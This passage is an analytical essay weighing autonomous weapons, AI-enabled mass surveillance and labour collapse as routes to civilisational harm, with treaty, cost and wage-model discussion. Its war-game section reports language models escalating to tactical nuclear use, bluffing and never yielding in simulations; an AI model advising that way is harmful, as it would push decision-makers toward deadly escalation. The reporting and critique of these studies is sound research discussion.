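Ukraine is closer to the last step. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that, after the Minab school strike, a Ukrainian drone developer recognised a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The drones are usually semi-autonomous because both armies jam radio signals near the front, so a pilot often loses contact in the last part of an attack. With newer software, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone follows it the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of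 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

A soldier still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. But once the software can recognise and follow a vehicle that a pilot has picked, letting it pick the vehicle too is a much smaller step than building the drone was. A fourfold gain in hits also gives armies a strong reason to keep automating.

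There is little evidence that anyone has taken the last step in combat. Activists say that drones capable of striking independently have been used in a few places but that no army has deployed them widely, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", but neither it nor the United Nations had confirmed their use on the battlefield by late August, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

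Russell's main example is the Kargu, an attack drone about the size of a dinner plate that a Turkish manufacturer unveiled in 2017. Later that year, Russell showed diplomats in Geneva a short film about swarms of tiny assassin drones, and the Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A 2021 United Nations report said that retreating fighters in Libya had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by weapons that included Kargus. Russell takes this as proof that autonomous killing has begun, but the report did not say how many people, if any, the drones had killed, and "remotely" could mean that an operator was involved.

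### Killing without soldiers

Most campaigners began by warning that machines would mistake civilians for soldiers. Russell now thinks this was a strategic mistake, because it invites the reply that better software will make fewer errors than people. American and British diplomats have argued that automatic targeting can protect civilians. Russell answers that this assumes armies would use the new weapons only as they now use piloted drones. If a weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but an army makes ten times as many attacks, five times as many civilians die.

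Russell thinks the greater danger is that one person could order killing on any scale. Autonomous weapons don't each need an operator, so a commander could launch a million as easily as ten. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls this scalability and compares it with the growth of nuclear bombs from tons to megatons. Russell imagines a shipping container of a million small drones that could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. A war fought with autonomous weapons could also grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious line, whereas a nuclear power has to cross one before it can kill that many people.

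Until now, killing on that scale without nuclear weapons has required many willing people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed at least half a million people and perhaps 800,000. That is about four deaths per killer at most. At the same rate, killing a million people would take 250,000 killers, and someone would have to recruit them, organise them and keep them loyal. Autonomous weapons could remove this dependence on willing people, which also limits a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

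Rwanda also counts against the argument, because it shows how quickly a government can find willing killers where hatred is strong enough. Its militias did most of their killing in about three months with machetes, clubs and guns. Autonomous weapons would therefore add most to the danger where few people would take part in a massacre, or where a small group with no army wants to commit one. The United Nations human rights office warned of the second case before the November conference, saying that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people, A News reported.

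The deaths so far are nowhere near a million. It would take more than 6,000 strikes as deadly as the one at Minab to reach that number, and that strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. Cheap drones have also not killed at anything like the rate in Russell's example. Ukraine alone made about 2 million drones in 2024 and more the year after, but by most estimates fewer than half a million soldiers on both sides combined had died from all causes by the start of 2026. Many of the drones only carried cameras, and many of the rest failed because soldiers jammed them, shot them down, hung nets over roads or hid underground.

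These limits apply less to an unprepared city. Soldiers in Ukraine have had years to adapt to drones, and they have jammers and nets that commuters lack. Autonomy also removes the radio link to the pilot, which is what most jamming disrupts. Even so, killing a million people would require buying or building an enormous number of drones, moving them near the victims and launching them before anyone reacted. A state could do this, but most of the states best able to do it already have nuclear weapons or large air forces, and other states have deterred them from using those. A small group would be harder to deter, but it would struggle to gather that many drones without attracting attention.

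Larger factories and cheaper drones could make supply less of a limit, but that limit would have to weaken a great deal before a group outside government could cause civilisational harm this way. The scalability argument depends on a weapon that nobody is yet known to have built in the necessary numbers. It is a good reason to expect worse massacres, but a much weaker reason to expect one of civilisational scale before the other pathways have done comparable damage.

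### Escalation at machine speed

Autonomous weapons could also cause escalation without a swarm. Russell mentions this more briefly, as the danger that a false alarm could set off real, automated retaliation. Suppose two rivals both allow their ships, aircraft and air defences to return fire automatically, because waiting for an officer's approval could mean losing the first exchange. One machine misidentifies a patrol as an attack and fires. The other side's machines fire back, and within minutes both sides have suffered real losses. Neither government can tell whether the other ordered the attack or something malfunctioned. If the early strikes have also damaged radars or communications that serve nuclear forces, a government may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and use nuclear weapons while it still can.

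Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. The Chicago exchange paused trading in the most important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon recovered, but there is no similar institution that can stop two armies at once.

People have broken such chains before. In 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But people also make fatal errors under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The strength of the argument depends more on whether anyone has time to notice a mistake before the other side responds than on whether machines make more mistakes.

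A near miss between the United States and China in spring 2026 shows why time matters. An American military analyst entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified it as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation (Ynetnews, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

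No autonomous weapon was involved, and even a violent boarding might have led to a diplomatic crisis rather than a war. The people in charge found the error because they had hours to think while the ship was at sea. They would not have had time to find it if a machine had acted on the same false conclusion within seconds.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated war games. In each game, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten games from a neutral start, ten after an invasion and ten after a cyberattack. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often through arms races and in ways that were hard to predict. A few games ended in nuclear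 attacks, most readily with a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through safety training.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn they announced their intentions and then chose what to do, so they could bluff. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

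These results are weaker evidence than they look. No lives were at stake, and a game that offers players a series of escalating options may encourage them to escalate. Neither team had people play the same games for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. AI companies have since replaced all the models tested. A language model playing a president is also very different from the software that decides whether a ship's gun should fire.

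But the games are relevant to the advice that leaders receive. According to CIGI, American forces used Claude to simulate battlefield situations in Iran, and a staff officer could easily mistake a model's tendencies in a simulation for a forecast of what the enemy will do. If the model's advice becomes more aggressive under a deadline, it will be worst in the crises where officers have the least time to question it.

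In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This rules out, at least on paper, the simplest way for a machine to start a nuclear war. It does not prevent machines from escalating a conventional clash before any leader understands what is happening. The strongest case that autonomous weapons come first is that such a clash could turn into a nuclear war, since nuclear arsenals already exist and could do civilisational harm in a day. In that scenario autonomous weapons would be the trigger, but the nuclear war would cause most of the deaths. Nobody has a good estimate of how often an automated clash would escalate that far.

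### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed limits on these weapons since 2014. Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. During one week of talks, the number of states ready to negotiate from the existing draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the United Nations General Assembly. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

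The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument over the next two years, and left open whether it would be binding. Advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia, Mint reported, though the United States also wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

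The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limit where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the rest. It cites as a precedent the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before those weapons had spread. But armies could get most of what blinding lasers offered in other ways, whereas a drone that still works when jammed is valuable to anyone at war.

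Russell prefers the precedent of biological weapons, which Richard Nixon renounced in 1969 after becoming convinced that cheap weapons of mass killing would make America less safe. The same self-interest could persuade large powers to give up small drones that hunt people, since these would help their weaker enemies most. The precedent is mixed, however, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly ran a huge programme in breach of it. As a compromise, Russell has discussed banning only the smallest anti-personnel weapons, modelled on an 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets. Under it, the great powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

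Such a ban might prevent the swarm in the shipping container, but it would do almost nothing about escalation, because it would allow the weapons most likely to start a war between nuclear powers. The ICRC's limits on where and how long weapons may operate would help more, but they would still let warships defend themselves automatically at sea, where American and Chinese forces already meet.

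## The case that mass surveillance comes first

The case for mass surveillance is mainly about lock-in, and it doesn't depend on anybody dying. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, have between them made most of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Governments already hold, or can buy, detailed records of what most people do and say.
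2. Until now, people's main protection has been the cost of reading those records.
3. AI removes most of that cost.
4. A government that can see all opposition forming can break it up early, so its people can no longer remove it.
5. Mass surveillance may therefore do irreversible harm before any other pathway does.

Dwarkesh Patel focuses on the money and staff needed for surveillance. Amodei is more concerned with power. He fears that a government with very capable AI could read all the world's electronic communications, "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

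### More data than anyone could read

American agencies can already get many of the records they would need for mass surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to much shorter periods. But agencies hold that the rule doesn't apply to data they buy from brokers. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, military buyers have reportedly obtained location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* describes how the Department of Homeland Security buys location data that advertisers gather through phone games and other apps.

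Agencies have long had far more data than people to read it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, recalled in an interview excerpted by New Savanna (2026) that one intelligence agency had said it would need eight million analysts to process a year's data properly. He had forgotten which agency it was, but an older case leads to a similar estimate. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. At that rate, keeping files on all 340 million Americans today would take about 5 million agents. COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against civil rights and anti-war groups, took 1,300 informants and at least 204 burglaries to cover only selected groups, according to congressional testimony by Hamadanchy (2026).

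### The price of watching everyone

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual benchmark for surveillance by people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 East Germans. It also had about 189,000 informers, or one for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported historians' earlier estimate of 174,000. An American force of the same relative size would need nearly 1.9 million staff and 3.8 million informers. If the informers were unpaid and each staff member cost roughly $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the force would cost about $190 billion a year.

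Language models can read text far more cheaply than people can. They process it in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. A person says very roughly 16,000 words a day, or 21,000 tokens, so 340 million Americans produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel put the price of a fairly good open model at 10 cents per million tokens. At that price, reading a transcript of everything Americans say would cost about $700,000 a day, or $260 million a year.

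Video takes many more tokens. Dwarkesh Patel counts 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States and supposes that a model processes one frame from each of them every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame. Each camera would then produce 8.6 million tokens a day, and processing the frames from all of them for a year would cost a little over $30 billion.

| Method | Workload | Cost per year | Cost per American |
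|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the Stasi's ratio | One officer per 180 people | $190 billion | $560 |
| A model watching every camera | 8.6 million tokens per camera a day | $32 billion | $93 |
| A model reading everything people say | 21,000 tokens per person a day | $260 million | 77 cents |

Dwarkesh Patel expects the price of a given level of AI to keep falling tenfold a year, which would cut the camera bill to about $300 million in two years. If the price only halved each year, the bill would still fall to about $2 billion by 2030.

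These estimates leave out a lot. Nobody has a microphone near every American, so the transcripts don't exist, and turning speech into text costs extra. Most cameras belong to businesses and householders, and somebody would have to connect them. A model also has to link what one person said today with what others said last month, which means reading much of the material more than once. At 100 kilobytes a frame, a month of images from every camera would fill about 2.6 billion gigabytes, which would cost about $50 million a month to store at 2 cents a gigabyte. The choice of model affects the total much more. One priced at $5 per million tokens would raise the camera bill to about $1.6 trillion, so a government would have to sift with a cheap model and use the better one only on what the cheap one flagged.

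The biggest omission is the cost of acting on the results. A model can identify a suspect cheaply, but officers still have to find, question and detain that person, and prisons need guards. So far, AI has cut the cost of finding opponents much more than the cost of repressing them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in contracts.

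That pattern could mean that places prone to unrest would have bought more anyway, so the researchers used the weather as a natural experiment. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, thunder and rain helped determine whether anyone in a given area joined in. Purchases also rose after unrest explained by the weather, by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces bought more high-resolution cameras too. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

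Beraja and colleagues used the same method to test whether facial-recognition AI suppressed protest. Weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on protest where police owned one standard deviation more of this AI, and half as much effect where they had also bought more cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference. Neither did AI bought by other government departments, which makes it less likely that well-run places just had both more technology and less protest. The result for cameras is the best support for the idea that the work of reviewing recordings used to protect people, since police gained little from recording more until software could analyse the footage.

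The effect of AI alone is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though the evidence is slightly stronger once the researchers control for differences in population. They also counted unrest from news reports, so censorship of the press could look like a fall in unrest. But they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is a less likely explanation.

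The effect the study measured is also far too small to make a government impossible to remove. Cutting weather-driven unrest by a quarter, or even by half, still leaves plenty of it, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. Police used phone records and cameras to track down some of the protesters, but they had not stopped the protests from starting.

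Surveillance has come closest to the threshold in Xinjiang, in western China, where the state has used AI against the Uyghur minority. According to a leaked government bulletin from June 2017, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps they called training centres. Organised opposition among Uyghurs became practically impossible. But the state already controlled the region, and it hired tens of thousands of extra police for the crackdown, so Xinjiang doesn't show that software can suppress opposition cheaply.

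### How repression pays for better AI

Chinese police contracts also improved the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that after a firm won its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore leads police to buy AI, their purchases fund better AI, and better AI makes later unrest less likely. A cycle like this could bring lock-in sooner than falling prices alone would.

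The same researchers tracked the exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. The purchases may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down would probably buy cameras and weaken the courts together.

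Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no such decline in their elections. They also made more deals, averaging about 18 imports each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Buying surveillance technology doesn't by itself make a country authoritarian.

### Surveillance in the United States

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks, Just Security reported. Anthropic was not among them. Its dispute with the Pentagon was also over its refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, backed Anthropic's restrictions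 in court. The Pentagon replied that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon doesn't count purchases from data brokers as surveillance, so this assurance leaves out much of the data Amodei was worried about.

Language models also make the purchased data more revealing. Older software linked records that shared a name or phone number. A language model can identify people from what they write and how they write it, and researchers have used models to match anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. Models can also infer political views that a person never stated, so an analyst could ask which people in a database are likely to join a particular protest. Just Security documents purchases, contracts and experiments of this kind, but no case of an American agency using a language model to profile the whole population.

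Legal limits are weaker than the court rulings suggest. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. In April 2026 *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Jeramie Scott, 2026) urged Congress to close the loopholes before renewing part of the foreign surveillance law, under which agencies also collect Americans' messages. Congress let that part expire on 12 June, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). Also in June, Donald Trump rescinded the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. The replacement includes a promise to respect civil liberties but no explanation of how.

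Americans have reversed mass surveillance before, but only after a leak. The National Security Agency collected records of nearly all their phone calls under a secret reading of a law that covered only "relevant" records. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and Congress restricted and later ended it. Amodei points out that AI tools need very few people to run them, which could let a government get around the safeguards that democracies rely on. Having fewer people involved would also make leaks less likely.

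### A forecast of democratic backsliding

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number then. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would join them, and a 5 per cent chance that the total would reach five or more.

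Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Their argument supports the view that AI threatens democracy, but it doesn't establish how much of the danger comes from surveillance. "Rapid" is also a lot to assume, since it means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

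It also takes much less for a country to become authoritarian than for authoritarian rule to be locked in. Germany, Japan and Italy were dictatorships in 1940 and are now among the democracies that might backslide. These examples are not very reassuring, though, because ending those dictatorships took a world war and foreign occupation, and another country would have to be strong enough to do that again.

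### False alarms

A government that wants to stop all opposition early has to find a small number of people in a very large population. Suppose that one American in 10,000, or 34,000 people, is organising serious opposition, and that a model correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag about 33,700 organisers, miss 340, and flag 3.4 million other people, so about 99 of every 100 people flagged would be there by mistake. If an officer needed a week to look into each case, investigating everyone flagged would keep about 70,000 officers busy for a year.

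Real models may do worse than this, and they are poor at indicating when they are unsure. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 per cent. A better model could recheck the list and shorten it, as long as it didn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Analysts might not correct the remaining errors, because they are more likely to get into trouble for ignoring a real threat than for pursuing a false one.

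In a country with working courts, millions of false accusations would probably discredit the system. A dictatorship could tolerate them more easily, since people who know that the innocent also get arrested may keep quiet about everything. But they would then also hide their views from the model, so the ruler would know less about who was really loyal.

### Can totalitarian rule last?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known analysis of lasting totalitarian rule, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived or soon became milder. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and both the Soviet Union and China eased their repression after Stalin and Mao died. The question is whether this was luck. If future rulers could learn to avoid both outcomes, totalitarianism would be one of the worst risks humanity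 faces.

Caplan thought that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because to last it has to pass power to people who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government could remove this difficulty because it would have no freer rivals, and new technology could also solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists better surveillance, behaviour control and life extension for leaders among the technologies Caplan had in mind.

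Caplan expected closed regimes to fall behind technically, which would be one reason for comfort. Evidence from China weakens that expectation, at least in facial recognition, where firms produced more new software after winning contracts that served political control.

Caplan nevertheless thought lasting totalitarianism unlikely. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. Spread evenly, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. The estimate is a guess that long predates today's AI, and a country could suffer lock-in for 50 years without a world government. Still, the worst version of the claim requires a regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, internal resistance and political change, and no totalitarian state has come close, according to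 80,000 Hours.

Nick Bostrom has given a respectable reason for building such a system. If a future technology let one malicious group kill billions of people, for example with an engineered virus, the authorities would have to stop every attempt in time. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom argued that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that the case for them is about as strong as the chance that such technologies are coming. He also discusses the drawbacks. But surveillance combined with global governance is almost exactly what Caplan feared, and a frightened public might accept it after one bad pandemic and then be unable to undo it.

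### How rulers lose power

Surveillance of the public protects a ruler from the public, which is often not the main threat. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds fell to coups by insiders, and only about one in ten to a popular uprising. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical ends of totalitarian states, but better surveillance of the public would do little to prevent defeat in a war.

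A ruler can also watch insiders, and AI might read a general's messages more thoroughly than any secret policeman could. But whoever runs the system becomes a threat to the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, over dinner. AI might reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust, but it would give those people more power.

East Germany is the hardest case for the claim that a government that sees everything can't be removed. In June 1989 the Stasi estimated that the opposition consisted of about 160 groups with some 2,500 members, so it knew fairly well what was forming. By the end of the year the regime had collapsed. Hungary had opened its border to the West, the Soviet Union would not send troops, and crowds grew too large to arrest. Despite the Stasi's information, the government could no longer count on anyone to use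 force on the scale it needed.

Dwarkesh Patel points to the border guards who refused to shoot, and expects AIs to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in government and the military, including soldiers and police, within 20 years. Amodei likewise thinks autocrats are limited today by what people are willing to do for them. If they are right, a ruler would need obedient machines, including autonomous weapons, to carry out arrests and break up crowds before surveillance could make the regime safe from its own people. Reading everyone's messages is already cheap enough for a large state, so when lock-in happens depends more on how soon the state can replace human police and soldiers.

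## The case that labour collapse comes first

Rulers need people to work and pay taxes as well as to serve as police and soldiers. Those who put labour collapse first think that AI will end the need for workers and taxpayers too, and that ordinary business decisions could bring this about without a war or a coup. An employer who can get the same work done more cheaply with AI has a reason to switch, and competitors then have to follow.

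The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He has since sounded less certain. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May 2026 he was "changing the narrative". A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called large and lasting job loss a "decent possibility" even if everyone tries to prevent it.

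Amodei worries mainly because AI replaces human thinking in general. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do. A bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal may now find that AI can already do that job too. Companies often adopt new technology slowly, but this may not give workers much time. According to a summary by the blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei expects start-ups with very few employees to replace the companies that hesitate.

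Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument from jobs to power in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off level by level, which they call "pyramid replacement". As wages and the taxes on them disappear, states and companies that live on revenue from AI no longer have an economic reason to educate, employ or support most of the population. The case depends on this last step, because mass unemployment alone might only be a very bad recession.

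### Why wages can rise and then fall

Wages have risen through two centuries of automation, so anyone arguing that labour will collapse has to explain why more automation would lower them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) offers an explanation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) The paper treats all work as a large number of small tasks. People can do every task, but machines can do only the simpler ones, up to a limit that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for neglecting another.

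A simple version of their model shows what happens. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines, computers and so on) and *L* the amount of labour, in units chosen so that one unit of either does the same work. If the tasks complement one another moderately, output is

Output = 1 ÷ [*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*]

The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. When *L* is 1, the wage equals (1 − *a*)² × output². The table gives the results for four units of capital and one of labour.

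| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Share of output paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which are the bottleneck. A lawyer who no longer has to search through documents can spend the whole day arguing cases. But as the list of human tasks gets shorter, workers crowd into those that remain, and each extra worker adds less. In this example wages peak when machines can do about 55 per cent of tasks. At 80 per cent, so few tasks need a person that some people have to do the same work as machines, for what it would cost to use a machine instead.

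Past wage growth is a poor guide to future wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which assumes ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that complement one another more strongly, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent.

Investment can delay the fall or prevent it. If capital in the table's example had grown from 4 units to 16 by the time machines could do 80 per cent of tasks, the wage would be 6.3 instead of 1, because so many machines would make the remaining human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, and if some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising as long as machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if automation goes faster. Those values include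 a very high return on capital, which speeds up investment, so the real limit is probably lower.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both keep growing, as they have for a century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many jobs but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) emphasises that wages may fall because automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

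The model leaves out things that could make the outcome better or worse. Its workers all have the same skills. In an extension where skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses its value. Another extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then eventually fall even in the slow future, because the scarce resource limits how much investment can help. But a society might insist on human priests, judges or teachers, and enough of these jobs would keep wages rising even if machines could do everything.

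### The labour share

The formula for the labour share is:

Labour share = (wages + benefits) ÷ gross domestic income × 100

By this measure, American workers received 58 per cent of national income in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that the figure was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The fall of 1.8 points in one year was about twelve times the average annual fall from 1980 to 2025. One year's change can mislead, particularly as the government revises these figures, but this is the best sign so far that the decline may have sped up.

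The government's other labour-share series, which covers businesses and starts in 1947, also reached a record low in 2026, at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter. It isn't clear that AI caused the fall. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. Weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad have lowered the labour share for decades, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). On a measure that Haver Analytics (2026) adjusted for some taxes, the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, before most companies had used generative AI. Haver wrote that the further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet", though its data ended in early 2026.

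AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. Companies are spending enormous sums on chips and data centres, and the businesses that sell them make very large profits. Those profits raise national income, so workers receive a smaller share of it even if they all keep the same jobs at the same pay.

In the table above, the labour share falls at every step, even where wages more than double. A falling share would support the case only if real pay fell too. Hourly wages were 3 per cent higher in November 2026 than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). After inflation, workers gained little or nothing. Daco blames much of that on oil prices, which have nothing to do with AI.

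### Jobs and layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, lower than when Amodei made his forecast. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, although economists had expected a rise of 90,000, and 178,000 people left the workforce. This is less alarming than it sounds because retirements and tighter immigration policy mean the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in 57 and a half years.

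Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The average monthly number of layoffs attributed to AI is about 0.3 per cent of that month's total.

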